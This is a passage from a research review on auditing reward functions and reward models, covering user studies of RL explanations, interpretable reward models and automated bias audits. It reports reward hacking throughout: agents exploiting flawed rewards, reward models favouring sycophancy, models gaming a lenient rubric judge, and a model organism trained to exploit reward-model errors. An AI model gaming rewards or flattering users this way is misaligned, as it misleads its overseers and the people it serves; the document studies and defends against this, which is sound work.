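| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The reported p-value for the difference in landings is 0.042. Recomputing it from the individual results shows that this value is one-sided and that the two-sided value is about 0.08. If one more person in the control group had written a successful reward, the difference would not have been significant even by the one-sided test. The study is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that the coefficient helps people tune rewards.

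Rewards with a coefficient below 0.5 all failed, and the two with the highest coefficients nearly always succeeded, but between 0.6 and 0.7 the coefficient hardly predicted the outcome. The coefficient measures whether a reward orders behaviour correctly, not whether an agent can learn from it. For example, the reward at 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That ranks good landings above bad ones, but an agent that cannot yet land rarely receives any points to learn from.

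Three of the rewards had signs that look plainly wrong. Two, one from each group, rewarded the craft for moving away from the pad, and a third, from the control group, gave 20 points for crashing. None of the three produced a landing on the pad. A wrong sign should be the easiest flaw to see in a readable reward, and these participants had descriptions of every feature. But the points for crashing may have been deliberate. When both clips showed a failure, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash, and a participant trying to match those preferences could conclude that crashing deserves points.

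A program chose weights about as well as the people who had the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues wrote a version of the coefficient that a learning algorithm can maximise and used it to fit the same eight weights to the 148 judgments. Agents trained on the fitted rewards reached the pad 70% of the time. Agents trained with the simulator's standard weights always reached it, so the eight features were sufficient and the difficulty was in weighting them.

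### When the ranking misleads

Ranking recorded behaviour can correct some mistakes that reading cannot. For example, the supervisor who mixed up the two switches would see the machine end up in the unsafe state and rank that run low, which would lower the coefficient.

The method helps much less with flaws that people can't see in a recording. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two researchers watched simulated robots trained on rewards that language models had written, and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.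 Force is hard to judge from video, so a person could easily rank that run too high. The low correlations are also partly due to the benchmark, because some of its scores rewarded strange behaviour such as hopping backwards instead of walking.

Some developers now use the coefficient without asking people for the comparisons. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write many candidate rewards for a racing game. A second model compared recordings of earlier agents, and a program kept the candidates whose returns best agreed with those comparisons. This avoids training an agent on every candidate, but if the second model misjudges the recordings, the filter will favour rewards that agree with its errors.

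### Other ways to expose consequences

The coefficient depends on someone having recorded the situations in which a reward fails. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, Jerry He and Anca Dragan built a tool that searches for those situations. The tool treats the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes only that it produces good behaviour in the environments the designer has looked at. Many "true" rewards fit that evidence. The tool then proposes the environment where the designer's next revision should narrow them down the most, and the designer revises the reward after seeing what the car does there.

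The 14 experts in the study wrote driving rewards that led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when they used the tool than when they saw random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor predictor of trouble. In one revealing case, the reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which none of the violation counts would have caught. For a reward that works only when food and water are close together, a tool like this might propose a layout the designer never saw, where they are far apart. However, the tool needs a simulator and a set of possible environments that includes the troublesome ones. The study was also limited to experts from the researchers' own institution.

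In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each environment, and a program then inferred a common reward that would explain all of them. They tested the method with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people planning a robot arm's movements. On average, the method took 51% less time than writing one reward for all the environments at once, and the resulting behaviour lost 70% less of the true reward in new environments. The advantage largely vanished when every environment contained all the features, because each small problem was then as complicated as the whole. The participants also had a picture of the correct path to aim for, which an auditor usually lacks.

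A person can also overlook a consideration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot that learns its reward from human demonstrations. If people keep a cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup. The robot therefore displays a message that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after reading such a message than after watching the robot's behaviour or receiving no guidance, so naming a neglected feature can help more than showing the behaviour. The robot can only ask about features on its list, so it doesn't help with a consideration that nobody put there.

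Knox and colleagues found flaws in published rewards for self-driving cars without needing new software. They reviewed 19 papers, ten of them closely, and applied eight checks.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a method instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it order trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway through a trip to staying parked |
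| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | One car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | All 10 did, in the researchers' judgment |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did its designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process had |
| Did the paper fully describe the learning problem? | 1 of 10 did |

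The check for risk finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same on average. With 10 points for a safe trip and −50 for a crash, five safe trips cancel out one crash, so the limit is one crash in six trips. Knox and colleagues compared the limits of the published rewards with a rough estimate of how often drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest reward, driving would have scored better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

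These results are good evidence that readable rewards make some audits possible. Knox and colleagues used a formula and two imagined trips to calculate that a reward favoured crashing, without training an agent. For nine of the ten papers, though, they wrote to the researchers for missing details. They also applied the checks themselves, with no comparison group, so the study doesn't show how well other auditors would do. The designers of the seven rewards that favoured a crash could read the same formulas, but apparently none of them had compared a crash with a parked car.

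## Showing people what an agent is rewarded for

Knox and colleagues had to imagine two trips and work out their returns to find flaws in driving rewards. Many trained agents already predict the return of each action before choosing one. Reward decomposition splits that prediction into named parts, such as dust and bumps, and shows each part as a bar. In several studies, the bars helped people judge what an agent prefers, but none tested whether people would notice that an agent prefers the wrong thing.

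### Splitting an expected return into parts

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has finished its run with 20 grams of dust in its bin and 3 grams left in the corners of the room. It can switch itself off, clean the corners, or tip out the bin and start again. Cleaning the corners takes 10 minutes and carries a 40% chance of one bump. Counting only the next pass over the room, the machine expects these returns:

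| Part of the reward | Switch off | Clean the corners | Tip out the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, 2 per gram | 0 | +6 | +40 |
| Bumps, −5 each | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Running time, −0.1 per minute | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Expected return | 0 | +3 | +38 |

A viewer can tell from the totals that the machine will tip out its bin, but needs the parts to see that it will do so for the sake of dust. Both displays add to the formula, since nothing in "2 points per gram" suggests tipping out the bin. But the tall bar is labelled "dust", which is what the owner wanted, so the owner still has to ask how an empty bin could lead to more dust. The bars are also the machine's own estimates, so no tall bar would appear if it had not yet discovered the trick.

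In symbols, let Q_c(s, a) be the total reward from part c that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The agent takes the action with the highest sum

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses networks trained with a separate output for each part of the reward, so the bars show the numbers the agent uses to choose its actions. Some other methods construct an explanation after training, which may misrepresent the agent.

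The bars add up future rewards, so they can correct the habit of judging a reward one state at a time. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pacman, a normal pill is worth 1 point, a power pill 5, and a blue ghost between 20 and 160. An agent trained on those rewards concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, though someone who reads the list of rewards might expect it to hunt ghosts.

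### Judging what an agent prefers

Septon and colleagues tested the bars on 127 people who watched a car on a highway and 159 who watched Pacman. For each game, they trained several agents with different priorities. One car earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants compared the parts of the reward in pairs and said which one the agent prioritized, or that it prioritized neither.

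The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Two groups saw short videos, and two saw still images with reward bars. Within each pair, one group saw typical moments and the other saw important ones, where the choice of action greatly affected the expected return. In both games, the groups that saw reward bars were significantly more accurate overall. The table gives the results for two hard comparisons, in which the agent only slightly preferred one part to the other.

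| | Car: speed over lane changes | Pacman: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, typical moments | 18% | 12% |
| Videos, important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Bars, typical moments | 44% | 20% |
| Bars, important moments | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so even the best group did no better than chance on the Pacman question.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined the bars with COViz, a video method that shows the outcome of the agent's chosen action next to what would have happened if it had taken its second choice. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three kinds, each with a different agent.

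| Share of preferences identified | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have improved its results, but the first study did not have this problem.

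Participants' confidence and preferences did not reflect how much each explanation had helped them. In both studies, average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for all three explanations, with no significant differences. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first, although it led to the fewest correct answers, and 53% ranked the combination last.

An earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared reward bars with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. Only participants who had both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who had neither. The bars helped more than the maps when people predicted the agent's next move, but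 success varied widely between decisions.

Bars may also become harder to use as rewards include more features, in line with Sanneman and Shah's experiments. The highway display already needed 15 bars, three for each of five actions.

### Why knowing a preference is not enough

The researchers deliberately gave these agents different priorities and did not treat any of those priorities as mistaken. A participant could correctly answer that a car's reward gives more weight to speed than to lane changes without considering whether it should.

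In the highway studies, for example, the bars left out the penalty for crashing. Every car lost 3 points for a crash, while some earned 8 for speeding up. The researchers made bars only for the three parts of the reward that earn points, so a participant could identify every preference correctly without learning how small the crash penalty was. An auditor would want to check that penalty but couldn't do so from the bars. The small penalty may not be a flaw, since a crash also ended the run and any chance of further reward.

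### Looking for a fault that people know about

Five other studies asked people to find or diagnose faults. In all five, participants knew that something had gone wrong, and none of the studies asked them to judge whether a reward was sound.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders. One could not see its own ship, but both earned similar scores. The researchers told 60 people that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor and asked them to identify it, first after watching videos of both agents and again after seeing 20 explanations.

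For half the participants, a neural network redrew a moment of the game with a small change that would make the agent act differently. In the redrawn pictures for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, because its position made no difference to that agent. The other half saw a similar recorded moment in which the agent had acted differently.

| | Redrawn pictures | Recorded moments |
|---|---|---|
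| Picked the faulty agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the faulty agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the fault after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the recorded moments clearly helped less than the redrawn pictures. Some redrawn pictures were blurry or impossible, while the recorded moments were real screens. But the recorded moments often differed from the original in many ways at once, including the position of the ship. The results for the redrawn pictures are good evidence that an explanation can expose a fault that people can't see in an agent's behaviour. However, participants only had to choose between two agents, one of which was certainly faulty, so the study doesn't show how often they would have called a sound agent faulty.

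*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets people search for evidence themselves. Users request clips from menus, such as clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The researchers built faulty drivers by joining two agents, so that a trigger event passed control from one to the other. Thirteen people who had studied AI then looked for the triggers, eight using the tool and five watching a fixed set of 40 clips.

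In one task, the second agent tried to hit other cars. This is the closest any of the five studies came to an agent with a wrong goal, but the researchers told participants about the collisions and asked only what triggered them. Four of the eight people with the tool submitted the correct trigger. Three of the five people with fixed clips rejected it for a more general answer that was only partly right.

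*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 people on a simulated robot that failed to make coffee. The researchers had changed the robot's surroundings, for example by moving an object it needed. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. One group of 37 also saw pictures of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants then described the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases.

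| Cause of the failure | With the extra pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The improvement is large, and the group with the extra pictures took no longer. But the method suits faults in which the world differs from what the agent expects, and a wrong reward need not cause such a mismatch. For example, the vacuum cleaner that tips out its bin finds the dust it expects on the carpet.

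Developers' own searches can have a similar blind spot. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five developers and designers of a game-playing agent started from games it had lost and looked at moments just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped. They found, for example, that it needed more training in situations where its bases were close to destruction. When an agent exploits a bad reward, its estimates may stay high, which would leave developers no drop to investigate.

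### A procedure for reading explanations

Some people may miss faults because they don't know how to work through an explanation. The US Army uses a debriefing procedure called After-Action Review, in which soldiers compare what should have happened with what did. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted this procedure for people who review AI agents.

The researchers recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They told participants that an agent would lose a game and asked them to find problems in its play. Everyone saw the same diagram of the agent's reasoning, which showed possible moves, the situations it expected to follow and its estimated chances of winning. A coin toss decided who would use a review procedure. Those who did examined the diagram one row at a time and could label each problem. They also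 had to explain why the agent had acted as it did and say what they would change.

The diagrams contained ten known errors. The agent made all of them itself, although the researchers exaggerated some that were hard to see. Five were wrong predictions, such as predicting two soldiers from a building that can produce only one per round. The other five were wrong estimates of who would win. In one case, the agent estimated a chance of winning of over 99% for one purchase and 0.1% for a nearly identical one.

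| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Known errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Wrong predictions found | 26% | 9% |
| Wrong estimates of winning found | 21% | 8% |
| Precision of reports | 18% | 12% |

The estimates of winning are the closest thing in these studies to a learned reward, since both put a number on how good a situation is. Participants without the procedure could see every faulty estimate but found only about one in 13. The procedure nearly tripled that rate, although participants who used it also spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain some of the gain. Precision was low partly because the researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but gave credit only for the ten known errors. Every group had the diagram, so the results show the value of the procedure,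 not of the explanation.

### More confidence without more skill

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them better at diagnosis. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) studied a simulated car that crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. Its program takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for a different sequence that would have prevented it. It favours sequences that change few actions, change recent ones and still work when other cars behave differently.

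The researchers divided 60 people into two groups and showed each person ten crashes with explanations. Both groups learned which action to change, but only one also learned what the car should have done instead. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and had to find the action to change and say how to prevent each crash. Nine of the test questions were usable, and each had only one correct solution.

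| | Told what to do instead | Told only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, the results in the first row differ by one answer out of 270. Yet the group with the fuller explanations reported significantly more confidence in its understanding of the agent (p = 0.0342). It also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable.

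The evidence about confidence is weaker than the evidence about accuracy. The study used one-sided tests on eight ratings, and none of the differences would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Participants also rated their general understanding, not their individual answers, so the study can't show how often they were confident in a wrong answer. Both groups received some explanation, so it is unclear whether either did better than people would have without one.

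Test design may explain part of the difference between this result and the coffee study's success. Singh and colleagues' participants could look at the explanation while they diagnosed a failure, as an auditor usually could, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic's had to learn from ten examples and apply the lesson to new crashes. But in the coffee study, the group that saw the extra pictures also reported more trust in the robot, which is worrying because the robot had failed in all four scenarios.

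People's confidence followed the evidence more closely when they could test their guesses. The researchers judged that six of the eight people who used ASQ-IT adjusted their confidence for good reasons. Four of those six became less confident after the clips contradicted their answer or showed that it was incomplete.

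## Making learned reward models readable

Researchers have tried several ways to make learned reward models as readable as hand-written rewards. Their papers include convincing cases in which the researchers themselves found a flaw, but hardly any evidence on how often other people would find one.

### The case for reading a learned reward

Gaebler and colleagues make perhaps the strongest recent case for readable reward models. Human judgments record which answer people preferred but not why, so a reward model trained on them can end up rewarding flattery without anybody noticing. If the reward is a weighted sum of named behaviours, flattery has its own weight, which developers can see and change without changing the others. The researchers argue that this makes choices about what to reward "easier to inspect, justify, and modify". Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward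 Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, add that it is otherwise hard to confirm whether a model "genuinely aligns with human values or simply exploits spurious correlations".

Reading a reward can also save time, because the alternative is to train a system on it and watch what happens. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that this alternative is expensive, and that bad behaviour may come from the training instead of the reward.

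Gaebler and colleagues support their case with a flaw they found. They scored answers on 89 rubric items, then fitted weights to predict how the language model Gemma ranked those answers when guided by Anthropic's document. One item covers sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A judge scores it by comparing the answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The document discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight was positive. After the researchers penalized sycophancy, the trained model's ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them. The same happened with arguments, which the training had not covered.

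Nobody had planted this flaw, and the researchers could see it in the weights before training anything. But they already knew where to look, because earlier studies had found that reward models favour sycophancy. A program can also rule out wrong signs like this one. The researchers fitted a second version that does not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviours.

Their rubric had another benefit, which did not depend on anyone reading it. When they made a set of job-recommendation judgments increasingly biased towards gender stereotypes, systems trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric could measure whether an answer treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured.

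### Heat maps of small reward networks

Early work used much smaller models. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps to learned rewards. One kind of map shows how much the reward would change if a pixel changed slightly, and another shows how much it changes when a patch of the picture is blurred. The researchers used the maps to guess what the network was doing, then tested that guess on pictures they had made by hand.

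This is how the researchers discovered that their grid-game network rewarded the absence of a visible goal block. The network receives one picture from before a move and one from after it. Applying the true rule requires the earlier picture, because the player covers the goal block on reaching it. The map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the later picture, so it could not be following the true rule. When they erased the goal block by hand, the reward rose to nearly 1. They note that an agent trained on this reward would head for any object that deleted all the goal blocks.

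They found another shortcut in a network trained to predict points in the Atari game Seaquest. The network relied mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player scores. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Hiding the display made the Seaquest network's predictions much noisier, but the effect on agents trained with that network was less clear.

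| Seaquest | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the display did not widen the gap between the two agents, as it should have if the shortcut were the main problem. The map had shown a real oddity in the network, but not how much it mattered.

The three researchers found all these flaws themselves, in networks they had trained, and did not test whether anyone else could find them. They also warned that their methods could give engineers "a false sense of security", because the methods are not guaranteed to reveal a problem.

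A decision tree can also approximate a reward network. Michaud and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted trees to an existing reward and ranked the features that mattered most. Russell and Santos proposed trusting the explanation if the features that mattered for single states also mattered overall, a check that involves no human reader. Michaud and colleagues object that the simpler model may omit the original's faults. For example, a tree based on dust and bumps might match a vacuum cleaner's reward network on every ordinary run but miss a large reward for tipping out the bin, which rarely happens. Bewley and Lecue's trees avoid this problem because the tree itself is the reward.

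### When different rewards produce the same behaviour

Even a fully readable reward can mislead a reader, because many different rewards lead to the same best policy. Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts in the hall and should return to its dock, which is beyond the kitchen. A plain reward gives 10 points for docking and 0 for everything else. Adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a discount factor γ of 0.9, doesn't change the best policy. Let Φ be 10 in the hall, 20 in the kitchen and 0 at the dock, where the run ends.

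| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |
| Kitchen to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Wait in the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |

The shaped reward appears to punish docking, and most readers would probably report a flipped sign. The discounted returns tell a different story.

| Behaviour | Plain return | Shaped return |
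|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the dock | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
| Wait in the hall forever | 0 | −1 ÷ 0.1 = −10 |
| Go to the kitchen and wait forever | 0 | 8 − 0.9 × 20 = −10 |

The −10 for docking is harmless here because every return has fallen by exactly 10, the value of Φ in the hall, so going straight to the dock is still best. If someone had flipped the sign in the plain reward, docking would also score −10, but the machine would never dock.

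Jenner and Gleave tried to remove such disguises before anyone looks at the reward. Their program changes the reward only by adding a shaping term. It searches for a function Φ that makes the reward simpler, either by keeping the average size of the rewards small, so that most moves earn about zero, or by keeping the reward from jumping between one step and the next.

The method worked well on hand-made rewards. The researchers disguised simple rewards for a 10 × 10 grid with shaping terms, some of them random, and the method recovered something close to the originals. It worked less well on rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations. On the grid, the simplified versions of these still looked noisy and were hard to understand. For a task in which a car has to climb a hill, they were clearer but also noisy. The method would have removed this noise if it came only from shaping,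 so the researchers concluded that it probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards.

As with the heat maps, the researchers judged the results from their own plots, without outside participants. They also caution that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from without changing the best policy. An auditor could therefore approve the simplified version of a reward even though the original fails in training.

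### Named parts inside language reward models

The reward models behind chatbots are far larger, but many already end in a weighted sum. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives the usual formula for an answer x to a prompt q:

r(q, x) = w · h(q, x) + b.

Here h is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Anyone can read the weights, but the numbers in h have no names. The newer designs replace h with named quantities.

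One approach uses separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Developers collect human ratings of each quality, train a layer of the network to predict them, and take a weighted sum of the predictions. Zhang and colleagues object that the ratings are expensive and that a reader still can't see how the network arrives at each score.

They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. In their largest model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads passages that activate a feature and labels it. Labels include "Calculations and programming", which has a positive weight, and "Harmful actions and advice",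 which has a negative one.

This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answers. That was the highest score in the researchers' comparison, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and the scores of other answers hardly changed. These results suggest that the design doesn't reduce accuracy and that its weights work as intended, but they don't show that a person can use the labels to find a flaw.

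The labels can be misleading. For example, GPT-4o gave the label "Ethical considerations" to a feature with a positive weight. Of the three sample passages, one warns against requesting sensitive information by email and another suggests talking about equality and respect. The third is a stock closing line that invites more questions. The model may therefore reward polite sign-offs as well as ethics, but a reader of the label would conclude only that it rewards ethics.

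Attempts to find unknown flaws this way have been discouraging so far. In the discussion of Riggs and Brinkmann's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), one of the researchers thought their version of the method was unlikely to find unknown spurious features across a large dataset. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also looked for undesirable features that raise the reward, and had more success with a method that doesn't use the model's internals.

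### Readable criteria with unreadable verdicts

Written rubrics avoid the labelling problem, because the criteria exist before any scoring starts, but they still depend on a judge's unreadable verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simple formula for the reward:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

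Suppose a user asks what to take for a headache. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, tells the user to ask a pharmacist about any other conditions, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable drug and its dose | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns people with kidney disease | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
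| Reward | | 2/10 = 0.2 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The lenient judge accepts answers that name a drug without a dose or make a general remark instead of giving a specific warning. Training on its verdicts would reward the chatbot for vague answers. An auditor who read the rubric would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in how the judge applies it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* documents such errors on a large scale. The researchers trained a language model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, they used three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had newly accepted. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

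A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The three strong models compared answers from before and after training with that judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

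The rubrics' weights may explain why. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A reader could have added up these weights before training and might have caught the flaw. But each prompt has its own rubric, and any one of them may look normal. To measure the imbalance, the researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria. They caution that the imbalance is only correlated with the worse answers.

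Newer methods are designed to make rubrics harder to exploit without relying on a human reader. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step, so the system never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the criteria before training.

Gaebler and colleagues' rubric may have avoided some of these problems because their training optimised the model less strongly against it. They used the reward to choose the best answer from a fixed set, then trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation might lead the model to exploit the rubric, and that they can't directly control any behaviour the rubric omits.

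### Evidence that people can read these models

Another way to make a reward model readable is to describe its preferences in words. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to compare two answers and name behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. For one reward model, 48% of their best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Some explanations may have failed because the edits changed other things too.

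That is at least a test of whether the explanations are true. The evidence for the other designs is more varied.

| Design | Main evidence that it is readable or useful |
|---|---|
| Heat maps (Michaud and colleagues) | Flaws that the researchers found in their own networks |
| Simplified rewards (Jenner and Gleave) | The researchers' own plots |
| Sparse features (Zhang and colleagues) | Example labels, one changed weight and benchmark accuracy |
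| Constitution rubric (Gaebler and colleagues) | One unwanted weight found and corrected, and predictable changes in trained models |
| Explanations in words (He and colleagues) | Score changes after edits, and ratings by a language model |

None of this evidence comes from asking outsiders to find known flaws, and such studies of learned reward models seem to be very rare. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* tested people, but on how well they understood a reward. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four human teams investigated a language model trained to exploit reward-model errors, not the reward model itself.

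The materials for a proper study already exist. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the judge that applies a rubric, then examined whether an AI agent could tell from the training logs when a model had started exploiting them. Researchers could give people the same task, with and without a readable view of the reward.

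### Finding flaws without reading the model

Testers have found some of the most specific flaws in reward models without looking inside them. They change one aspect of an answer and check whether the score moves when it should not. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used measurements of this general kind in *One Bias After Another* and found that biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy persisted in five recent reward models.

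Arcuschin, Conmy and Atticus Wang automated the search for biases that nobody has thought of. A language model looks at sample answers and their scores and suggests features the reward model might favour. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. The program keeps features that raise the reward but make the answer worse according to a separate judge, then generates variations on them and repeats the process.

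The researchers applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new data. On questions about politics, for example, the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search found this bias by accident, after one sample answer contained a typing error. A person reading the model's features would probably not have thought to check the spacing. The model also rewarded false details about invented events.

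They planted three simple biases to see what their method would miss. The first step of the search could suggest the right feature even when that feature's effect on the score was small compared with random noise. This step worked best when some sample answers had the feature and others did not, and it could not suggest a feature that none of the answers had. The test used only ten trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

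*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of ten changes that should not affect which of two answers is better. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the answers, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. The test measures the reward model's confidence in the better answer, σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and worse answers. If a change cuts the difference in scores from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%, although the model still ranks the answers correctly.

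The program divides the average fall in confidence by its standard deviation to get an effect size. To check whether chance could explain the fall, it randomly flips the signs of the individual differences many times and counts how often the result is as large as the real one. It also corrects for having run several tests.

The researchers audited 26 reward models on chat questions. Their table shows that 22 lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change, and 15 did so under changes to both prompts and answers, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 21. Translating the answers lowered the confidence of all 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms lowered that of 20. ArmoRM, which uses separate scores for named qualities, still lost confidence under both of these changes, although it handled changes to the prompt well.

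Some of these drops may be reasonable, since a person who asks a question in English might care less about the difference between two answers in another language. But the drops predicted problems in training. The researchers used five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones to train two chatbots each, one on clean data and another on data with the same kinds of changes. The higher a reward model's risk score, the more often the second chatbot lost to the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is good evidence that the audit detects real problems, though it covers only ten models and the kinds of problems the audit was designed to detect.

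People still have to decide what counts as a flaw, even when the tests are automated. In the search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a language model judged which answers were worse, and the researchers then removed any candidate biases they did not consider undesirable. One of the 17 remaining biases was a preference, in conversations about conspiracy theories, for suggesting that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional, which many people would call good advice.

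## Audits of language models with planted objectives and biases

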